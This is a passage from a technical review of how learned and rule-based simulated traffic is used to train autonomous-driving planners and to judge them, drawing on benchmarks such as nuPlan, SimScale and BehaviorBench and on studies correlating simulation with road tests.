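| TrafficSim | 10.73% | 4.52 m | 29.44 m |
| Adversarial imitation | 13.83% | 5.19 m | 29.02 m |
| Artificial swerves | 15.75% | 6.88 m | 26.88 m |
| 2020 latent model | 14.82% | 7.16 m | 26.39 m |
| ESP | 19.38% | 8.76 m | 24.73 m |
| MTP | 19.54% | 9.89 m | 26.46 m |
| IDM | 22.05% | 10.49 m | 29.17 m |

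TrafficSim's data could replace recordings as training data. The planner's error was 7% lower than with real data, its collision rate was about the same, and it made 5% less progress. The table has no error bars, so these small differences may be noise, but the gap between TrafficSim and IDM is far too large to be noise.

A simulator's collision rate poorly predicts how useful its data will be. IDM's cars had the second-lowest collision rate, but their data produced the worst planner. The adversarial model's cars crashed in 10% of cases, and their data produced the second-best planner, after TrafficSim's. Closeness to the recordings predicts usefulness much better. The seven simulators rank in the same order by best-of-15 error as by planning error, except that ESP and MTP swap places. Some of this agreement comes from the test's design, because the planner copies paths and the error measures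 distance from a recorded path.

Suo and colleagues call this data augmentation, but they never added the generated snippets to real data. They also tested only in open loop, so the scores don't show whether the planner could recover from a mistake. The planner couldn't learn how other road users respond to it, because the snippets were generated before its training began. The comparison may also slightly favour TrafficSim, because the simulator was trained on more scenes than the subset used to start the snippets. It could therefore pass on driving behaviour from recordings that the real-data planner never saw.

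### Adding simulated data to real data

Simulated data can supplement real recordings even when it cannot replace them. *WorkIng* (2026) trained planners for motorway work zones on scenes from CARLA, a simulator with hand-designed streets and traffic. On real roads, planners trained only on these scenes had errors of 7 to 9 m and collided in 5.5% to 7% of cases. Adding the same kind of scenes to real training data cut the error by 7% to 15% and collisions by 18% to 45%, compared with real data alone.

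Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, studied how such gains grow with the amount of simulated data. Their planners drive from camera images, and the real data are about 100,000 nuPlan scenes. SimScale creates new training examples from each scene in four steps:

1. It drives the ego vehicle off its recorded path for 4 seconds, so that it ends up to 20 m further ahead or behind and up to 2 m to the side.
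2. The other cars respond according to IDM.
3. A substitute expert shows how to drive for the next 4 seconds from the new position.
4. A 3D reconstruction of the street supplies the camera images.

This resembles DAgger with a program as the expert, except that SimScale picks the detours instead of taking them from the planner's own mistakes. Tian and colleagues tried two experts. One looks up a recorded human path that leads back to where the real driver ended up. The other is PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given everyone's exact position. They also tried training GTRS-Dense, a planner that rates thousands of candidate paths, using only scores for the candidates and no expert path.

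The next table shows results on two benchmarks, scored out of 100 for safety, progress, comfort and rule-following. Each result with simulated data comes from the best of these training variants. The two GTRS-Dense rows use different image networks.

| Planner | Hard scenes, real data | With simulation | Ordinary scenes, real data | With simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
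| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

More simulated data didn't help every planner. With PDM-Closed as the expert, DiffusionDrive improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the total data. LTF stopped improving and began to get worse once it had as much simulated data as real. Tian and colleagues attribute this to LTF predicting only one path. As SimScale adds examples from the same street, the planner sees more ways of driving through it and averages them, as the network at the junction did when it headed for the kerb. Data from the expert that always returns to the recording also stopped helping sooner than data from PDM-Closed, which found a wider range of solutions.

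Simulation raised the hard-scene score of the smaller GTRS-Dense by 22.4% with 10,000 real scenes, and the gain was about the same with 100,000. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a clear benefit mainly when real data were scarce. But its open-loop test used Waymo scenes that were mostly routine driving, which a large set of recordings already covers well. Simulated data probably matter most in situations that are rare in recordings, so a test of ordinary driving would miss much of the benefit.

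### How much do reactions add?

Tian and colleagues also generated data in which the other cars did not react to the ego vehicle. The table shows GTRS-Dense's scores on the hard scenes.

| Simulated data | Examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Non-reactive, two rounds | 141,000 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Reactive, two rounds | 120,000 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| Reactive, three rounds | 167,000 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

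Reactive traffic gave better results from fewer examples. But non-reactive data accounted for 5.4 of the 6.1 points that the smaller model gained after two rounds, and 3.7 of the larger model's 4.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from putting the car in unfamiliar positions and showing it what to do there. The benchmark also uses reactive traffic, which may favour planners that trained with it.

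The hard benchmark also resembles the training data because its second stage consists of 4,164 synthetic scenes made with the same reconstruction technique as SimScale. Its first stage has 244 real scenes. Simulation raised scores by 0.8 to 5.3 points in the real stage and by 5.6 to 7.6 in the synthetic stage. The planners may have learned to recover from being off course, which the synthetic stage tests, or they may partly have got used to reconstructed streets. The gains on the ordinary scenes, which are all real, were smaller, at 0.8 to 2.9 points, but are harder to attribute to familiarity with reconstructed streets.

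SimScale simulates traffic with IDM, a rule-based model, and Tian and colleagues list IDM's limited variety among their limitations. IDM data were nearly useless in Suo and colleagues' experiment, where the planner learned by copying the IDM cars themselves. SimScale's planner copies only the expert or learns from scores, so unnatural driving by the other cars does less harm. Nobody has repeated SimScale's experiment with a learned model in place of IDM, so it is unclear how much the planner would gain from more realistic reactions.

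### Practising in learned traffic

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) trains a planner to recover when its own mistakes take it off course. The planner drives for 2 seconds in half-second steps, then plans again from wherever it has ended up. The loss compares the new plan with the recorded path, which teaches the planner to steer back. A learned network drives a random selection of the other cars, each toward a goal taken from its recorded path, and the rest replay their recordings.

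Compared with training on recorded situations alone, this reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and by up to 79.5% at busy junctions in another dataset, DeepScenario. A mixture of reactive and replayed cars worked best. Yadav and Meisen tested the model only against replayed traffic, to keep the traffic network's errors out of the results, so the improvement is unlikely to come from exploiting the network's weaknesses. But testing this way may also help explain why the mixture did best, since some of the training traffic behaved exactly like the test traffic.

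The method is better suited to teaching recovery than negotiation. Like other training that steers a model back to the recording, it penalises reasonable alternatives, such as pulling out early when another car brakes to make room. Keeping the practice drives to 2 seconds limits this problem.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. In *SceneStreamer*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used it to train planners in traffic generated by a token model, which also generates traffic lights and lets road users enter and leave. They report that these planners were more robust and coped better with new environments.

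### Learning the simulator's mistakes

A planner that imitates generated driving copies the simulator's errors about as often as they occur. A planner that learns by trial and reward can do worse, because it learns whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulated drivers are unrealistic. Suppose that in rollouts like the earlier yellow-light scene, stopping leads to a rear-end collision in 5% of cases and driving through leads to a crash in 2%. A planner trained to avoid collisions will learn to drive through, even if real drivers almost never hit a car that stops. Schofield and colleagues expect planners penalised for the simulator's mistakes to become overcautious or avoid other road users. If simulated traffic always gave way, planners would instead learn that pushing in is safe.

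*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) measures how well a planner drives in traffic it did not train in. The planner was trained by self-play, the method described earlier for building simulated drivers, and tested in 1,000 Waymo scenes chosen for their interactions. When the other cars were copies of the planner, it caused almost no collisions. Among IDM cars, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps.

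The next table gives the planners' scores out of 100 in the same scenes. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. PDM-Closed did not train in any of these kinds of traffic.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.2 | 24.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 |
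| SMART | 33.8 | 28.1 | 36.8 | 38.3 |

A lower score in unfamiliar traffic does not prove that a planner has adapted to its training traffic, because the new traffic may simply be harder. All three planners do worse with IDM cars than with self-play cars. PDM-Closed can serve as a control:

$$\text{familiarity} = \big(S^{\text{trained}}_{\text{old}} - S^{\text{trained}}_{\text{new}}\big) - \big(S^{\text{control}}_{\text{old}} - S^{\text{control}}_{\text{new}}\big).$$

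Here $S$ is a planner's score in the old or new traffic. When the traffic changes from self-play to SMART, the self-play planner loses 12.2 points and PDM-Closed gains 1.2, so about 13 points of the self-play planner's score seem to depend on familiar traffic. With IDM as the new traffic, the estimate is only about 9 points, and the two planners lose similar shares of their scores (24% and 18%). The IDM comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the collision rates and the SMART comparison.

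More varied training traffic should help. Distelzweig and colleagues say GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, narrowed the gap by giving its drivers many different mixtures of rewards, so that some were cautious and others pushy. Training GigaFlow took ten days and 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

Another precaution is to limit how much the planner can depart from what it learned from people. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a closed-loop driving challenge, uses reinforcement learning in the simulator AlpaSim on 1,761 scenes. It freezes the original planner's 48.3 million parameters, trains about half a million added ones, and penalises changes to the planner's earlier behaviour. AXE also sets aside 441 scenes for validation. Testing on held-out scenes can show that a planner has memorised particular streets, but not that it exploits flaws in the simulator, because the same simulator runs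 both sets.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) has a more thorough set of tests. It fine-tunes Diffusion Planner, a published planner, on its original nuPlan data plus dangerous scenes in which another car acts as an attacker. The tests cover four kinds of scene:

- 616 new dangerous scenes from the same generator
- 640 dangerous scenes from a different generator
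- the 559 original scenes behind the dangerous ones, without the attack
- 60 nuPlan recordings

A planner that improves only on the 616 scenes has probably learned patterns specific to the generator. One that has become safer by braking at everything should do well in both sets of dangerous scenes, but make less progress and brake hard more often in the original scenes. The paper also trains a planner on the same starting scenes without the attacks, to separate their effect from that of extra training. The 616 scenes were chosen because the published planner, or one retrained only on its old data, had failed or come close to the attacker in them. This selection puts the planner retrained on old data at a disadvantage, but does not affect comparisons among the planners trained on generated scenes.

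## How simulated traffic changes the verdict on a planner

In a 2021 test by Bergamini and colleagues, switching from replay to SimNet's traffic removed nearly all of a planner's rear collisions. The planner was trained by behaviour cloning and based on a published design called ChauffeurNet, with artificial swerves added to its training data. Bergamini and colleagues also counted other kinds of error, and the table gives the number of each kind.

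| Error | Replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Too passive | 32 | 124 |
| Far from the recorded position | 19 | 27 |

Some of the 60 rear collisions happened because the planner stayed stopped at a green light until a replayed car drove into it. In SimNet's traffic the car behind waits, so the same fault counts as passiveness. But passiveness rose by 92 cases while rear collisions fell by 58, so at least 34 of the new passiveness cases were not relabelled rear collisions.

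### A planner that waited for its neighbours

In these cases, Bergamini and colleagues found that the planner would not pull away at a junction if the cars around it were standing still. This is causal confusion, in which an imitator learns to act on something that accompanies the right cue instead of the cue itself. In recordings, the light turns green and the neighbouring cars start moving at almost the same time, so a network can use either to predict when the driver will start, and training hardly penalises it for using the wrong one.

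Replay hides the mistake because the neighbouring cars set off when the real ones did, whatever the ego vehicle does. Their movement prompts the planner to start the ego vehicle too. In reactive traffic, the car behind can't start until the ego vehicle does, and the ego vehicle doesn't start until that car moves, so both stay still.

The count of 124 probably overstates how often this planner would get stuck on a real road. SimNet also learned by imitation, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that its cars have the same fault. A real driver in the next lane would pull away at the green light and prompt the planner to move, while a SimNet car may stay still. The planner would still get stuck on a real road whenever the only other car at the light was the one behind it.

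### SMART drivers in the nuPlan benchmark

Hagedorn and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained a 7-million-parameter SMART model on nuPlan recordings and used it to replace the IDM cars in the benchmark's simulator. Each test lasts 15 seconds. The score, out of 100, rewards progress, comfort and keeping clear of other vehicles, and drops to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

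They used three sets of scenes:

- 1,090 ordinary scenes of 14 types
- 280 hard scenes, the 20 of each type on which PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, had scored worst
- 30 lane changes with extra cars added by hand, ten each in light, medium and dense traffic

The 14 planners include the recorded human driver, whose path the simulator replays. The table shows the ordinary scenes and the ten dense lane changes.

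| Planner | Method | Ordinary, IDM | Ordinary, SMART | Dense, IDM | Dense, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | – | 80 | 76 | – | – |
| IDM planner | rules | 77 | 77 | 63 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 89 | 62 | 46 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules and learning | 93 | 89 | 61 | 46 |
| PLUTO | rules and learning | 87 | 84 | 48 | 37 |
| GameFormer | rules and learning | 82 | 78 | 28 | 37 |
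| DTPP | rules and learning | 64 | 62 | 73 | 24 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 83 | 78 | 16 | 27 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 77 | 72 | 74 | 42 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 70 | 65 | 61 | 0 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 56 | 50 | 61 | 0 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 55 | 53 | 26 | 0 |
| Urban Driver | imitation | 51 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 66 | 29 |

On ordinary scenes, every planner except the IDM planner lost between 2 and 8 points. The losses were mainly in the scores for progress, comfort, collisions and time to collision, which depend on how much room other cars leave. Scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit changed little.

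Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic distorts planner rankings. The distortion is slight on ordinary scenes, where only GC-PGP and PDM-Open swap places and CaRL goes from a three-way tie to a one-point lead. On the hard scenes, two pairs swap. The order changes far more in dense lane changes, where DTPP falls from second place to ninth.

The paper also finds that imitation planners lose the most points in easy scenes and rule-based planners lose the most in hard ones. The evidence for the second finding is weak because it comes from only two rule-based planners. They lost 4.5 points on average in the hard scenes, compared with 2.8 for imitation planners, but the IDM planner lost 7 and PDM-Closed only 2.

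In lane changes and at the start of turns, many planners' scores fell less than elsewhere or even rose, because SMART drivers, unlike IDM cars, respond to cars in neighbouring lanes. The extreme case is an IDM planner among IDM cars, which ignore each other until they share a lane. Replacing the traffic with SMART raised that planner's score by up to 12% in some types of scene. A planner can therefore score poorly on interaction in IDM traffic because of how the simulated cars behave.

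### Where learned planners break down

In light traffic, several planners handled lane changes better in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, but in dense traffic most did much worse. Hagedorn and colleagues describe a tipping point for learned planners and a smooth decline for rule-based ones.

The contrast is real for PlanCNN and GC-PGP, which scored 61 in dense IDM traffic and failed all ten scenes with SMART. But with only ten scenes, a single failure can lower a planner's score by 10 points. CaRL's scores in IDM traffic were 63, 38 and 66 as density rose, which looks more like noise than a trend. PDM-Closed also avoids a worse score partly because it cannot change lanes. It stays where it is and receives 46 points for that.

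CaRL was trained in IDM traffic, and Hagedorn and colleagues take its fall from 66 to 29 as a sign that the traffic a planner is trained in matters.

### One future per scene

SMART normally picks each simulated driver's next movement at random from its predictions, but here it always used the most probable one. This makes every run repeatable, so two planners that drive identically get identical scores. But the traffic loses its variety, and variety is much of the reason for using a learned model.

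Suppose that when the ego vehicle edges towards the next lane, 60% of drivers would brake and 40% would close the gap. If the simulator always picks the most probable movement, the simulated driver brakes every time. A pushy planner that scores 90 when the other car yields and 0 when it doesn't will get 90, while a patient planner that waits for a larger gap gets 70 either way. If only 45% of drivers braked, the same simulator would never have the driver yield, and the pushy planner would get 0. If the simulator instead drew the driver's movement at random using the original 60/40 split, the pushy planner would average 54 and lose to the patient one.

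The implementation allows random draws, and Hagedorn and colleagues leave that test for later.

### nuPlan-R and the opposite result

nuPlan-R also replaced nuPlan's IDM cars, this time with cars controlled by a diffusion model. On randomly chosen scenes, the replayed human's score rose from 75.86 to 94.25, Diffusion Planner's rose from 83.21 to 88.46, and PlanTF's rose by 6 points. The IDM planner's score fell from 72.42 to 70.75, and PDM-Closed's fell by 1 point.

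The two papers seem to contradict each other, since learned traffic lowers the scores of imitation planners in one and raises them in the other. On the hard scenes, which both papers used, their scores in IDM traffic differ by less than 2 points for PDM-Closed, PDM-Hybrid, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, so the opposite results must come from the learned traffic.

A likely explanation is how much of the traffic is learned. The diffusion model controls only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle, chosen by distance, relative speed and difference in heading. The other cars follow their recorded paths. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the same hard scenes with all traffic replayed, so we can check this explanation. The first three columns below come from that paper, and the last comes from Peng and colleagues.

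| Planner | Replay | IDM | SMART | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66.0 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF | 69.7 | 61.6 | 57.5 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 75.7 |
| GC-PGP | 43.2 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 46.1 |

Planners score much the same under nuPlan-R as under replay. All five nuPlan-R scores are within 4 points of the replay scores and more than 6 points from the IDM scores. On the random scenes, the first four planners are within 1 point of their replay scores. Urban Driver matches less closely, but the papers may have used different versions of it.

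The replayed human's score fits this explanation. That driver follows the recorded path and cannot respond to anything. The path suits the traffic in which it was driven, so the human scores 94 on the ordinary scenes in pure replay. If a simulated driver makes a different but reasonable choice, such as pulling out earlier, the replayed human may run into it. The human's score therefore measures how closely the traffic follows the recording. Neither the rise to 94.25 nor the fall to 76 with SMART shows whether the simulated drivers are better or worse.

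Imitation planners benefit from replayed cars in a similar way, because they stay near the recorded path, where the other cars left room for the human driver. On nuPlan's measure of closeness to the human driver, PlanTF scores 89 and PDM-Closed scores 42. This is consistent with the explanation, but PDM-Hybrid scores 84 and still does poorly in replay.

Another possible explanation is that the diffusion drivers are more humanlike, so the scene unfolds much as it did in reality. Peng and colleagues found that the traffic matched recorded times to collision better than IDM did, but replaying most of the cars would also improve that match. Rerunning the planners with the diffusion model controlling every car would separate the two explanations.

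The added measures in nuPlan-R also show how a planner earns its score. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed and PlanTF avoid a major failure about equally often (80.9% and 79.4% of scenes), so an engineer concerned mainly with crashes would see little difference between them. But PlanTF reaches at least half marks on every core measure in 67.3% of scenes, compared with only 46.7% for PDM-Closed.

### When the traffic decides which design is better

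Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues report a case in which the choice of simulated traffic reverses a design decision. Their planner, BIBeR, evaluates the same candidate paths as an older planner, SPDM. SPDM assumes that other cars will keep their current speed. BIBeR starts from a learned prediction of what each car will do, then repeatedly adjusts its plan and the predictions to each other, so its predictions can include a car making room for it.

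On the 30 lane changes, SPDM scores higher than BIBeR in IDM traffic, 84.1 to 81.2, but BIBeR scores higher with SMART drivers, 70.0 to 63.4. IDM cars barely react to cars in other lanes, so a team that tested only in IDM traffic might conclude that reasoning about other drivers' reactions isn't worthwhile.

The SMART result may make BIBeR look slightly better than it is. BIBeR's predictor and the SMART drivers both learned from human driving, so its predictions suit SMART traffic better than IDM traffic. With so few scenes, one or two failures could also explain a gap of this size. SPDM did slightly better than BIBeR on the ordinary scenes with SMART drivers.

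### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, the 2026 benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, includes aggressive, normal and cautious drivers and a mixture of the three, in addition to the IDM, SMART, replay and self-play traffic described earlier. One network produces all three styles. It was trained by self-play with its reward weights as an extra input, and fixing those weights at test time sets the style.

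The table gives scores on 1,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes. The "Combined" planner uses PDM-Closed by default and switches to the self-play planner when every plan PDM-Closed evaluates would fail.

| Planner | IDM | SMART | Aggressive | Cautious | Mixed styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 63.9 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 47.7 | 51.6 |
| Self-play | 58.1 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| SMART | 48.1 | 46.6 | 41.7 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
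| Combined | 69.1 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |

PDM-Closed beats the self-play planner in IDM and SMART traffic but loses to it among drivers with styles. This may be partly because those drivers also learned by self-play, so their behavior is familiar to the self-play planner. The combined planner leads in every column, which is better evidence of its quality than a lead in just one.

All four planners do worst in cautious traffic. In the 1,000 scenes that Distelzweig and colleagues chose for their interactions, PDM-Closed scored 20.8 among aggressive drivers and 8.4 among cautious ones. Slow, hesitant cars block the road, and PDM-Closed can't go round them to reach its goal. A tester who added only aggressive drivers would miss this weakness.

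These styles are stress tests, not a sample of real drivers. They score 0.68 to 0.70 for realism, close to IDM (0.67) and below SMART (0.74), and nobody has measured how common each style is on the road. BehaviorBench also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, so testing on it could not have revealed the fault in the planner that waited at a green light.

### Measuring a simulator by how much it disagrees with replay

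Chang and colleagues asked whether SPACeR's drivers are useful for measuring planner quality. They collected 38 planners that deliberately varied widely in quality: 18 trained by self-play, 10 IDM planners and 10 that sample smooth paths along the lane. One of the sampling planners ignores collisions, and the self-play settings included rewards for crashing or leaving the road.

Each planner drove in replayed traffic, among drivers from a token model fine-tuned with CAT-K, and among SPACeR drivers. The replay scores correlated less with the scores from SPACeR's traffic than with those from the token model's traffic. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that SPACeR's drivers are more reactive and make the evaluation of unsafe planners more realistic.

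A lower correlation with a flawed test is not enough to show that. A simulator that gave out scores at random would have a correlation of zero with replay. Suppose replay scores correlate at 0.8 with results on real roads, and a new simulator's scores correlate at 0.8 with replay. Its correlation $r$ with the road could then be anywhere in the range

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)} = 0.64 \pm 0.36,$$

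which runs from 0.28 to 1. If its correlation with replay were only 0.5, the range would be −0.12 to 0.92, so the new simulator could no longer be perfect.

In the paper's examples, which are more informative, a car driven by the token model hits the ego vehicle, while a SPACeR car slows down and avoids it. This braking removes false collisions, but a simulated driver that always slowed down would also hide a planner's mistakes. Checking whether SPACeR's drivers yield as often as people do requires comparing them with recorded or real encounters.

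### Comparing simulation with the road

All the comparisons so far are between simulations. They show that the verdict on a planner differs when it is tested in learned traffic rather than with replay or IDM. To show that the verdict is better, someone would have to compare it with how the same planners perform on real roads.

The industry accepts this standard. Waymo's *simulation city* (2021) states that simulated results must predict real ones, including how other road users react. According to *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a manufacturer must establish that simulation correlates with physical testing to meet United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in limited conditions.

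The most detailed published figures come from NVIDIA's *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which paired real drives with simulations of the same events, 138 at junctions and 75 on bends. The distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane's centre each had a correlation above 0.9 between the real and simulated drives.

They use the correlation to save road tests. Let $F_i$ be the result of a real drive, $G_i$ the result of its simulated twin, and $G'_j$ the result of one of $k$ further simulations with no twin. The estimate of average performance on the road is

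$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i - \beta G_i\big) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j,$$

where $\beta$ depends on how strongly the two are related. If the $n$ paired scenes happened to be unusually crowded, their simulated distances will be smaller than those in the other simulations, and the formula raises the road average to compensate. For distances at junctions, 138 real drives with 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real drives alone.

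The correlation can be high even if the simulator is biased. If simulated cars always passed exactly 2 m too close, it would still be perfect, so the high figures do not show that the traffic is realistic. They also come from one version of the driving software, so the correlation reflects differences between scenes, not between planners. A narrow street, for example, brings cars close together both on the road and in simulation. If the other simulated cars repeat their recorded paths, their distances from the ego vehicle should closely match those on the road, as long as the ego vehicle drives much as it did there. Neither measure counts collisions, and Luo and colleagues warn that rare dangers may not show up in average performance.

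Another of their experiments compared a low-compute open-loop test in nuPlan, with non-reactive traffic, to closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic. The results suggest that the two agree least where reactions matter. At junctions, they correlated at only 0.43 on how often the ego vehicle came within a second of a collision.

Other studies concern what the car's cameras see. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares how a driving system behaves on a real route and in two simulations, with three runs of each. The system finished the route every time with images reconstructed from the real street, but never with an ordinary simulator's images. In *RECAST* (2026), changing only how the other cars were drawn changed the same planner's results. A poor result for a planner that drives from images may therefore be due entirely to the images rather than to how the traffic behaves.

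Some tests are validated only against another simulator. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares a less computationally demanding test with nuPlan's closed-loop scores and finds a strong correlation, but such a test can only be as sound as nuPlan's own traffic. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a published planner to a new vehicle and city. Conventional further training raised its open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%. The closed-loop test is a better guide to repeated decisions than the open-loop score, but it used generated video rather than driving on real roads.

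A direct test would rank several planners on the road, then check whether replay, IDM or learned traffic comes closest to reproducing that order. Five planners would be enough to be informative, because a random ranking of five matches the true order only once in 120 tries. Ranking them on the road would be the most expensive step. Suppose one planner needs a human to intervene twice per 1,000 km and another three times. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 20,000 km of driving with each. Milder events, such as another driver having to brake hard, happen more often, so comparing planners on those would take fewer kilometres.
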